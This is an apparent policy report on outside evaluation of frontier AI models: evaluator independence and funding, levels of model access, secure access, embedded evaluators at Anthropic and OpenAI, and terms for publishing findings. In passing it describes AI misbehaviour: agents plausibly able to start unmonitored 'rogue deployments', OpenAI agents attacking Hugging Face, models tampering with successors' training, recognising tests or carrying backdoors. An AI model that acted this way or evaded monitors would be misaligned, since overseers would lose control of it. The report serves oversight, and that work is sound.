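| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Frontier companies don't own or govern the evaluator | No other significant business, and no pay that depends on findings | No one yet, though the signatories want enforceable standards |
| Anthropic | Evaluator holds no equity in the company | Evaluator doesn't depend on the company financially or operationally | Anthropic |
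| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditor discloses financial relationships | Standard contract terms, with new payment models to follow | A proposed accreditation programme, with a proposed oversight body above it |

An assessor can also depend on a company for facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels that partly measure this dependence. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. The proposal recommends the lowest level, which it equates with the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. It sets the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considers the top two infeasible for now. METR is not reported to have taken equity in Anthropic, yet its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic. Better rules about money would not have made that assessment less dependent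 on the company.

### Who would check the assessors

*Frontier AI Auditing* would take the choice of qualified assessors away from developers. An accreditation programme would issue certificates at several tiers, with endorsements for specialities, so a firm could qualify to judge cybersecurity but not biology. Firms that lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia.

An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the accredited firms. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

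The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would certify auditors too. The biggest difference between the two designs is government approval. A body that the companies set up without that approval could raise the general level of competence, probably sooner than a public one would. But the companies would then have two chances to influence who judges them, when the body certifies auditors and when they hire one. Because assessors are scarce, introducing strict certification now might also leave companies with only two or three to choose from.

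### Payment that doesn't depend on the result

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors. It may pay them directly or subsidise their use of its models, for example with credits. Some decline because of their organisation's philosophy. OpenAI says that payment never depends on an assessment's results, and that it pays because assessors need stable funding to keep up with its models.

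This meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on payment. It removes the crudest incentive, where an assessor earns more for a favourable report, but it leaves the assessor's interest in being hired again. Suppose an assessor earns $2 million a year from one developer. It thinks it has a 90% chance of another contract if its report is favourable and a 60% chance if the report is harsh. The expected cost of writing the harsh report is

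(0.9 − 0.6) × $2 million = $600,000

for the next year alone, and more if the assessor hopes for several years of work. No clause in the contract makes payment depend on the findings. The assessor may be wrong about the probabilities, and the developer may have no intention of punishing anyone. The assessor's belief is enough to create the pressure.

Declining payment removes this problem, but an organisation that exists to study frontier models still needs access that only their developers can grant. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 can't address. This pressure may be worse for an unpaid non-profit than for a consultancy with many other clients, because losing access to one developer's models could remove much of the non-profit's reason to exist.

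To weigh these pressures, readers need to know who received what. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 call the assessor the "Supplier" and class the agreement's terms as OpenAI's confidential information, so an assessor would apparently need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter instead calls for evaluators to be free to speak openly about the broader terms of their work.

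### Accenture at Anthropic

On the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over the next five years. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) therefore includes the evaluator's own expected investment.

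Anthropic and Accenture already had a substantial commercial relationship. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In an earlier deal, the two companies agreed to co-invest in a centre inside Accenture that designs Claude-based products for Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore stands to gain when businesses adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales even if Anthropic's evaluation fee never changed.

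Accenture fails the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Whether it meets Anthropic's own criteria depends on how one reads them. A firm with Accenture's range of clients doesn't depend on Anthropic for survival, and it could move its programmers to another coding tool. But moving that many people would be expensive, which is a mild form of operational dependence. Anthropic evidently thinks Accenture qualifies, since it listed the firm among its evaluators in the same announcement as the criteria.

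Anthropic gives sensible reasons for the partnership. Accenture helps companies and governments in many industries to use AI, so it knows how models behave in ordinary workplaces. It might spot an agent exceeding its instructions in a way that a laboratory test would miss. That knowledge is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but Anthropic also works with SecureBio and has given a METR team employee-like access. In October, Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Having several evaluators reduces the damage that one with a conflict of interest can do, if they are all free to publish their disagreements.

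Anthropic also acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. This is a good explanation for paying an evaluator directly, but it does not explain choosing one that also sells Anthropic's products, since Anthropic could have paid a firm that had no other business with it. A firm of Accenture's size with no stake in any AI company would probably be hard to find. If so, it would be better to limit Accenture to subjects where its commercial experience helps, and to leave the public verdict on catastrophic risk to evaluators without a sales partnership.

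### Goodfire at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes all four as independently evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Unlike the others, Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), will use its own commercial platform to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs.

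Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. That description seems right, because someone who debugs a training run is helping to make the model. Goodfire could hardly claim independence from the development process if OpenAI later asked it to confirm a safety claim about the same run. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, most of Goodfire's work is supplementation.

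Goodfire's ownership makes its independence harder to judge. Citing The Information, Mowshowitz says that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out. If Anthropic still holds that stake, one of OpenAI's closest competitors partly owns a firm that is examining OpenAI's models. No one has shown that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but wouldn't prohibit it.

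Medical guidelines handle a similar problem more strictly. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which treat a panel member's tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant and let that member discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. OpenAI could apply the same rule by using Goodfire's skills in the training work and leaving any public judgement to the other three assessors. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot do provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which is more than the Forum asks of its members.

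### Donors, colleagues and friends

An assessor that refuses money from AI companies can still be influenced by people who own stakes in them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, held no equity in them as an organisation, and had carried out no paid evaluations when it updated the policy in November 2026. It also bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it.

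Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, provide 32% of Transluce's revenue, so a sceptic could suspect its assessment of OpenAI of harshness as easily as of leniency. That figure may understate the connection, because Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave. It would exclude a gift from someone who left Anthropic a month earlier and funded it with the same shares.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that a lack of independence affects the whole field. According to him, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that create or support many of the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to oil companies' investors funding the organisations that inspect oil companies. He judges independence by METR's own standard, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew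 the full details would trust an assessment materially less.

The comparison with oil is stronger on appearances than on actual bias, because many of these charities give money out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. An evaluator who wanted to please such donors would have a reason to exaggerate the danger and little reason to play it down. Shared careers are a more plausible source of leniency, since people may hesitate to condemn the work of former colleagues or of a company they hope to join.

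METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026) quoted this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concluded that METR is not a meaningful check. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be disqualified, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors can act against a bank without its agreement, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

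METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against Gyges's charge of bias, since a captive assessor would be unlikely to publish them. METR also agreed each time that the overall risk was low. That may be because the risk was low, but outsiders can't currently test whether bias explains the agreement instead. Gyges is right about authority, because nothing in METR's arrangement obliges Anthropic to act on a finding or to invite METR back.

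Strict rules on careers and friendships would also exclude many of the best people. Someone who can tell whether a training run has gone wrong has probably worked at an AI company or alongside people who did. A four-year look-back like that of *PNAS* would be a sensible rule for disclosure, but as a ban it would exclude anyone who had worked on a company's models since 2022, which is most of the modern industry's history. The cardiologists' compromise would probably work better. Recent employees could advise an assessment team, and people without such ties would sign the conclusions.

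### A pooled fund

A pooled fund would address the problem of repeat business by taking hiring decisions away from the companies that pay. Members would contribute each year under a formula agreed beforehand, and a board with no ties to any of them would choose assessors and assign them to models. The fund would fix an assessor's pay before the work began, and no company could reduce its contribution because it disliked a report. In the example above, the harsh report would no longer cost the assessor $600,000, because the developer would have no say in next year's contract.

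The Frontier Model Forum could seed such a fund. Its members already pay it fees, and it has raised money for research through its $10 million AI Safety Fund. It has also said that the assessment field can't reach the necessary depth and scale without "sustainable funding models", though it has not said what those models should be.

The cost looks manageable. The previous section put the need at roughly 17 full-time teams for all six members. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI. If every team were that size and each person cost $500,000 a year with overheads, the total would be 17 × 6 × $500,000, or $51 million a year, before computing costs. That is $8.5 million for each member. Anthropic's expected investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, nearly four times the $51 million. Seed funding the size of the AI Safety Fund would pay for only about ten weeks.

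The Forum could conveniently start the fund but is poorly suited to keeping it, because its board's control would let the member companies jointly choose their own assessors. Although some members might be pleased to see a harsh report about a rival, they share an interest in cheap, quick and undemanding assessments. The Forum could avoid the problem by giving the money, and the power to appoint assessors, to trustees with no links to its members. It would also have to decide how to treat developers outside the Forum, such as SpaceX, which could otherwise contribute nothing and still use assessors that its competitors had helped to train.

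A government-funded institute doesn't need developers' fees, but its priorities can change with the government, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. Funding assessors from both sources would make them less dependent on either.

Neither government funding nor a pooled fund would give an assessor a right of access. Anthropic kept the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, out of its testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. Assessors paid from a pooled fund would face the same refusal unless members had to promise, when they joined, to admit whichever assessors the fund's trustees sent.

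## What access and information assessors receive

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to give outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect sensitive intellectual property, such as training data and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The rule resembles "least privilege", a principle in computer security that gives each person only the access their task requires. An assessor who never received the weights can't leak them. The rule does little to hinder an assessment when both sides know in advance what the assessor needs. Someone rerunning a biology test needs the questions, the marking scheme and the model, but not the company's plans for its next data centre.

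The rule works badly when the assessor is looking for a problem that nobody has identified. Only the company knows which logs, documents and model versions exist, so the assessor can't ask for the one that would reveal the problem. The Forum doesn't specify who decides what is "necessary", so in practice the company decides. It acknowledges that frameworks for access are at an early stage, and that clear guidelines on what access suits each type of assessment would make outside work more meaningful.

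### Access for each type of assessment

The Forum has made a start on such guidelines, in scattered remarks about what each type of assessor may need.

| Type of assessment | Model | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | A version nearly identical to the one the company tested | Exact prompts, scoring rubrics and procedures |
| Methodology review | None | Test specifications, the reasons behind them, scoring rubrics and statistical methods |
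| Holistic review | None | Risk analysis, descriptions of the system and methods, test results, thresholds and acceptance criteria |
| Open-ended assessment | A version representative of the release, and perhaps one with limited safety training | Existing documentation, and perhaps notes on known capabilities |
| Adversarial testing | A version with representative safeguards | Known vulnerabilities and the company's rules on acceptable content |

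The access and information assessors receive depend mostly on the work they do. Those attacking a safeguard need the real one, and a list of known weaknesses saves them from spending a week rediscovering those. Holistic reviewers need complete documents, although the Forum warns that a detailed description of a safeguard could also help someone defeat it.

The Forum is most hesitant about the version with limited safety training. For open-ended work, it thinks a representative version and existing documents may be enough, and that the version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". It doesn't discuss letting assessors fine-tune the model or read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), even though METR and Apollo Research were reading GPT-5's reasoning at about the time the Forum published its report.

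### How access changes what assessors find

Suppose an assessor gives Heron, the invented flagship model, 100 biology tasks, and the company's threshold is 50%. The company supplies only the version that customers will get, which refuses 80 tasks and solves 11 of the other 20. The assessor reports a score of 11%, far below the threshold, but a helpful-only version would have solved 55 tasks and exceeded it.

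A careful assessor would notice the refusals and point out that Heron solved 11 of the 20 tasks it attempted, or 55%. But a 95% confidence interval on 20 tasks runs from about 33% to 77%, which is too wide to show whether Heron is over the threshold. Those 20 tasks are also a poor sample, since they didn't trigger a refusal and are probably the least dangerous. A safeguarded model may also give vague answers without openly refusing, which an assessor could easily mistake for ignorance.

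Testing only the helpful-only version leads to the opposite mistake. If refusals are unrelated to how hard a task is, a user's chance of getting a working answer is roughly

P(success) = c × s

where c is the model's underlying capability and s is the chance that a request gets past the safeguards. For Heron, c is 0.55. An ordinary user with s = 0.2 succeeds 11% of the time, and a skilled attacker who gets 60% of requests through succeeds 33% of the time. A report that gave the danger to the public as 55% would overstate it in both cases. The 55% would become the right figure if someone stole the weights or found a reliable way past every safeguard. An assessor therefore needs both versions to estimate c and s separately.

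In SecureBio's agent tests of GPT-5, the safeguarded model refused every prompt, so SecureBio could measure capability only with the helpful-only version.

What assessors know about a model can matter as much as which version they test. The UK AI Security Institute had non-public details of GPT-5's safeguards and got past all of them, while FAR.AI did not. The extra information may explain the difference, though the two groups probably also differed in skill and in how much time they had.

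### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define it more concretely in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They surveyed published evaluation reports and research on testing methods, and separated access into the model, information about it, and time.

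Assessors can have three depths of model access. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible token. White-box access adds the model's full internal state, including its activations (the values it computes while processing text) and gradients (which indicate how small internal changes would affect its output). Combining these depths with information and time gives three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

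| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access before release, including helpful-only versions, versions from during training, and the model's raw reasoning; ability to switch safety filters off | Fine-tuning on the assessor's data; control over how the model samples its replies; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards an objective the assessor sets; direct access to the filters |
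| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about the company's own tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed test methods; settings for tools and sampling | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, when the release decision depends on the result |

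Each level of access makes particular kinds of test possible. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an assessor with black-box access has to estimate that chance by asking repeatedly and counting the right answers. After 10 attempts the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.14, so the assessor might well see one right answer or five. With token probabilities, the assessor can read the 30% directly from a single run. This helps much less when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it produced in that run.

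Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusal training has only hidden, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. White-box access can reveal problems that prompting is unlikely to find, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues point out that even an assessor with the full training data would find a backdoor very hard to detect by prompting, so extensive information about a model doesn't replace deeper access to it.

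Access and information are less useful to assessors who have little time. An assessor with a few days can't read hundreds of pages of internal test reports, let alone design tests in response.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators still usually had days rather than weeks of access. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week each. No company appeared to have allowed more than 20 business days, disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, or let outside evaluators use white-box methods on a closed model. Access was better in some other respects. OpenAI had offered supervised fine-tuning and token probabilities as early as 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how they worked.

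Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum that the Code requires, but many well-known assessments have fallen short of its time requirement, including METR's of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information and acknowledge that companies may give more access than they disclose. Even so, it is odd to equate AL1 with the Code's "best practice" standard when companies rarely meet its time requirement. They think companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risk.

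### Giving access securely

Companies' main argument for restricting access is security. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has examined this argument in the most detail. Its *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project.

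The guidance lists seven security risks, ranging from theft of the model to accidental exposure and access that stays open after an assessment ends. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, with high ratings for tampering, bypassed safeguards, weaponisation and lingering access. Read-only access to the internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Sending prompts and seeing evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, although a determined thief could use a model's answers to train a copy.

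The ratings measure the risk of each kind of access, not the extra risk of giving it to an assessor. Prompting rates high for bypassing safeguards, for example, but every customer can prompt the model after release, and finding such bypasses is often the assessor's job. Early access to a helpful-only version adds more risk, because a thief who obtained the assessor's password would get an unreleased model that answers any harmful request. Companies therefore have a much better security reason to control that version closely than to limit ordinary prompting. The authors describe their ratings as indicative and open to revision.

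The leak of Meta's LLaMA model supports the Forum's caution about weights. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and all of it, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Companies can still allow white-box testing while protecting the weights, either by letting assessors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on company servers or by having them work on site. Hurel and colleagues also recommend controls such as passwords that expire automatically, hardware security keys and logs of what each assessor did. They make the developer responsible for every technical control, so giving assessors more access takes more of its staff's time.

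Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Attackers nonetheless stole a METR key to public models in 2026, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased helpful-only model would have been far more serious.

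The two groups also disagree on what the levels contain, although Hurel and colleagues say they use Charnock's taxonomy. Charnock and colleagues put a model's raw reasoning and its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. A company that promised AL1 access could therefore withhold the reasoning and still keep its promise under Hurel's definition. A shared vocabulary would help assessors negotiate only if everyone agreed on such details.

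### From selected models to internal information

OpenAI said in November 2025 that, by default, it gave outside assessors information and models that it intended to make public or that were ready for production. It provided helpful-only versions or non-public information when an evaluation required them. For GPT-5, it gave testers early versions of the model and selected results from its own tests and, where necessary, kept no record of their data. Organisations testing cybersecurity and biology received versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's reasoning directly.

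This model access was close to AL1 and considerably more generous than the Forum's wording. But OpenAI granted each addition separately, after someone decided the evaluation needed it. An assessor could receive excellent access for testing virology and still know nothing about how OpenAI's staff used the model.

Holistic reviews gave assessors a different kind of access. For METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic provided existing internal materials, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For the review of its February 2026 report on automated research, Anthropic shared a version containing five passages it had removed from the public text, according to METR (2026). These reviewers learned a lot about Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic had already chosen the subject and written the argument.

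Four Forum members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, went further between 16 February and 16 March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how staff used AI, how the company monitored it and how quickly its capabilities were improving. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a model it was about to release.

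METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing public models, because it depends partly on how well each company monitors its own agents.

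Companies in the pilot still chose what to share, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through without METR disclosing it. METR has said that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected how it designed the pilot. It tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor.

This pilot is the best public evidence of deep access at Google and Meta, but it provides little information about what either company gives an assessor before an ordinary release. METR also lists Amazon among the companies that have taken part in its pilot risk assessments and given it access to models. The list does not include Microsoft. The Forum's case study of Microsoft's GPT-4 testing dates from 2023 and concerns a model that OpenAI built.

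### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues for going further. Until recently, outside testers often received only a final version shortly before release, which the paper considers too late and too narrow for three reasons. A misaligned model could cause serious harm inside the developer before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. And models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

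Apollo argued that testing a final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported that METR helped to investigate the incident and read thousands of logs on a company-supplied laptop.

These reasons also show a limit of the AL scale, which Charnock and colleagues designed for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. An assessor could have AL3 access, with every activation and internal test report, and still not know whether the company's staff had switched off a monitor last week. Finding that out requires access to the company's records and people.

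Embedded access would also help with the problem of models recognizing tests, if assessors could read logs of a model doing ordinary work for staff. A routine coding job contains fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario. The logs wouldn't show how the model would behave in a rare emergency, so assessors would still need to run their own tests.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Gyges quotes the full pledge.

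Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to IT之家, their access to internal tools and systems roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with that team.

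Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It hopes deep access will let evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does.

METR's access at Anthropic reverses the Forum's approach to information. Under the Forum's minimum-information rule, an assessor has to justify each item it receives. METR's staff can look around first and decide afterwards what matters. They can follow an odd pattern from one system into another, or ask an engineer over lunch why a test was cancelled. But their access is benchmarked against that of Anthropic's risk team, so they probably can't see anything that team can't.

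Six people also can't read everything. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic supports her point, since researchers at both organisations were left uncertain despite the access.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. Access depends on the assessor's task and can include unreleased models, versions saved during training, source code, training data and internal monitoring records, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026). Researchers who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its equipment.

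Each organisation has its own subject:

- **METR** is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts), looking for abnormal behaviour that internal tests and monitors may have missed.
- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors.
- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests to see how well they detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
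- **Goodfire** is monitoring training by analysing signals inside the model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed terms. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" covering training, evaluations and internal use. They will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn if narrow access prevented it from answering any of these questions.

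Some of this access is deeper than anything Charnock and colleagues found ten months earlier. Source code and training data go well beyond AL1, and Goodfire's work on internal signals looks like an early outside use of white-box methods on a closed model, though Goodfire is working partly as a contractor. The Forum lists training data as something to protect, and OpenAI is protecting it by controlling where and how assessors see it instead of withholding it. The four-month period is also much longer than the three days Apollo reportedly had with GPT-6 Astra.

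The access is narrow, however. Suppose a Transluce researcher reviewing alignment tests hears that one team's agents have been running without a monitor. A METR researcher at Anthropic who heard the same thing could probably look for the records with tools already on their laptop. The Transluce researcher's task covers tests, so they would probably have to ask OpenAI to widen it. Apollo's task covers internal use, which might include the problem, but Transluce could tell Apollo only if both their agreements allowed it.

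OpenAI's protocols provide for revising the scope of an assessment, resolving disputes and talking to employees. If OpenAI agrees quickly to reasonable requests, these provisions could let assessors pursue many of the questions that come up during the work. Otherwise, assessors will mainly answer the questions that they and OpenAI thought of beforehand.

### Whether OpenAI has met the September pledge

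OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that he had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, praised the choice of assessors and noted that it was voluntary, but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

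OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the Accord doesn't mention employee-level access, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's claim is plausible. He also noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, which he took as a sign that the company may be retreating to the weaker commitment.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that "employee level" doesn't mean much. Companies with good security restrict what their own staff can access, and an ordinary OpenAI employee probably can't open the training data for the company's largest run. An assessor with scoped access to that data may see more of what matters than most employees. Scoping also requires each organisation to choose a question it can answer, and four teams with different skills may find more than a single team with a general remit would.

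The argument is a good defence of the pilot as research, but Altman had endorsed a proposal for checking on a company, which requires broad access. Amodei's evaluators were supposed to verify that the company followed its safety practices and to report incidents. That work requires looking in places the company hasn't thought to direct them, and OpenAI's assessors can do so only within their assigned areas. By early December 2026, OpenAI hadn't met the September pledge.

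The pilot could still lead to the fuller arrangement Mowshowitz hopes for. OpenAI calls it a first phase. A convincing second phase would give at least one of the four organisations access comparable to that of OpenAI's own safety staff, with no end date or list of approved subjects.

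## How findings are published and whether they change decisions

The Frontier Model Forum wants third-party assessments to produce "actionable recommendations that can meaningfully inform developer decision-making", and it expects assessors to keep their confidentiality agreements. It doesn't give assessors a right to publish or require developers to respond to their findings. The Forum lists protocols for sharing findings as an area that needs further work.

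Suppose outside virologists test the helpful-only version of Heron, a fictional company's flagship model, two weeks before launch. It scores 55%, above the company's threshold, and the virologists recommend a stronger filter. A manager reads their report, disagrees and launches the model on schedule. Both sides have followed the Forum's guidance. The public doesn't know that the virologists objected, and the company's board may not know either.

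Some governments have started to work on how to report evaluation findings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes reporting principles for developers, government agencies, independent researchers and outside evaluators. Such principles can help evaluators write a good report, but the virologists' contract may still let the developer decide whether anyone else reads it.

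### What an OpenAI assessor could publish in 2025

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with pre-release assessors in November 2025. The agreements allow an assessor to use its work for research and academic publication, as long as the use isn't commercial. The assessor must leave out confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in advance to its release, and must submit every publication to OpenAI for written approval.

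The definition of confidential information covers the terms of the contract, the assessor's own work product, and anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research through the work. It also covers the outputs of any model, including unreleased versions and snapshots, that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the proposed publication date. A helpful-only version normally never reaches the public, so its outputs stay confidential after the product launches.

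Another excerpt, which appears from its wording to come from a different agreement, is looser. It ends confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the generally available version of a model without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative and doesn't identify which assessors signed which terms.

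If Heron's virologists had signed the stricter terms, they would need the company's written approval to publish the 55% result, before or after launch. If the company refused, they probably couldn't disclose that either, because they would have learned of the refusal through the work.

The looser terms would let the assessors test the version that customers get and publish the result. But that version scored only 11% because of its refusals. The assessors would have to wait two years to publish the 55% score that had worried them, and could do so only if the company didn't treat it as a trade secret. Heron would probably be obsolete by then, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 13 months after GPT-5.

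The looser excerpt also permits disclosures required by law or by a court. Neither set of published terms contains an exception allowing an assessor to warn a regulator that hasn't asked for information.

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It cites reports they published after such reviews, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the earlier o1. OpenAI also publishes some unfavourable results itself, such as the UK AI Security Institute's successful attack on GPT-5's safeguards.

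Some control over publication is reasonable, because transcripts from a helpful-only model could contain usable instructions for a weapon, and an assessor who has misunderstood a test should hear about it before publishing. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to these reasons for refusing publication, and they set no deadline for its answer. Readers also can't tell from the published reports how many others OpenAI turned down, if any.

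### The terms in 2026

Assessors negotiated better terms in 2026. In a pilot with four Forum members early that year, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

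For its later work at Anthropic, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are more detailed. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, there will be two public reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

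Under a more unusual rule, Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If it finds no record, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

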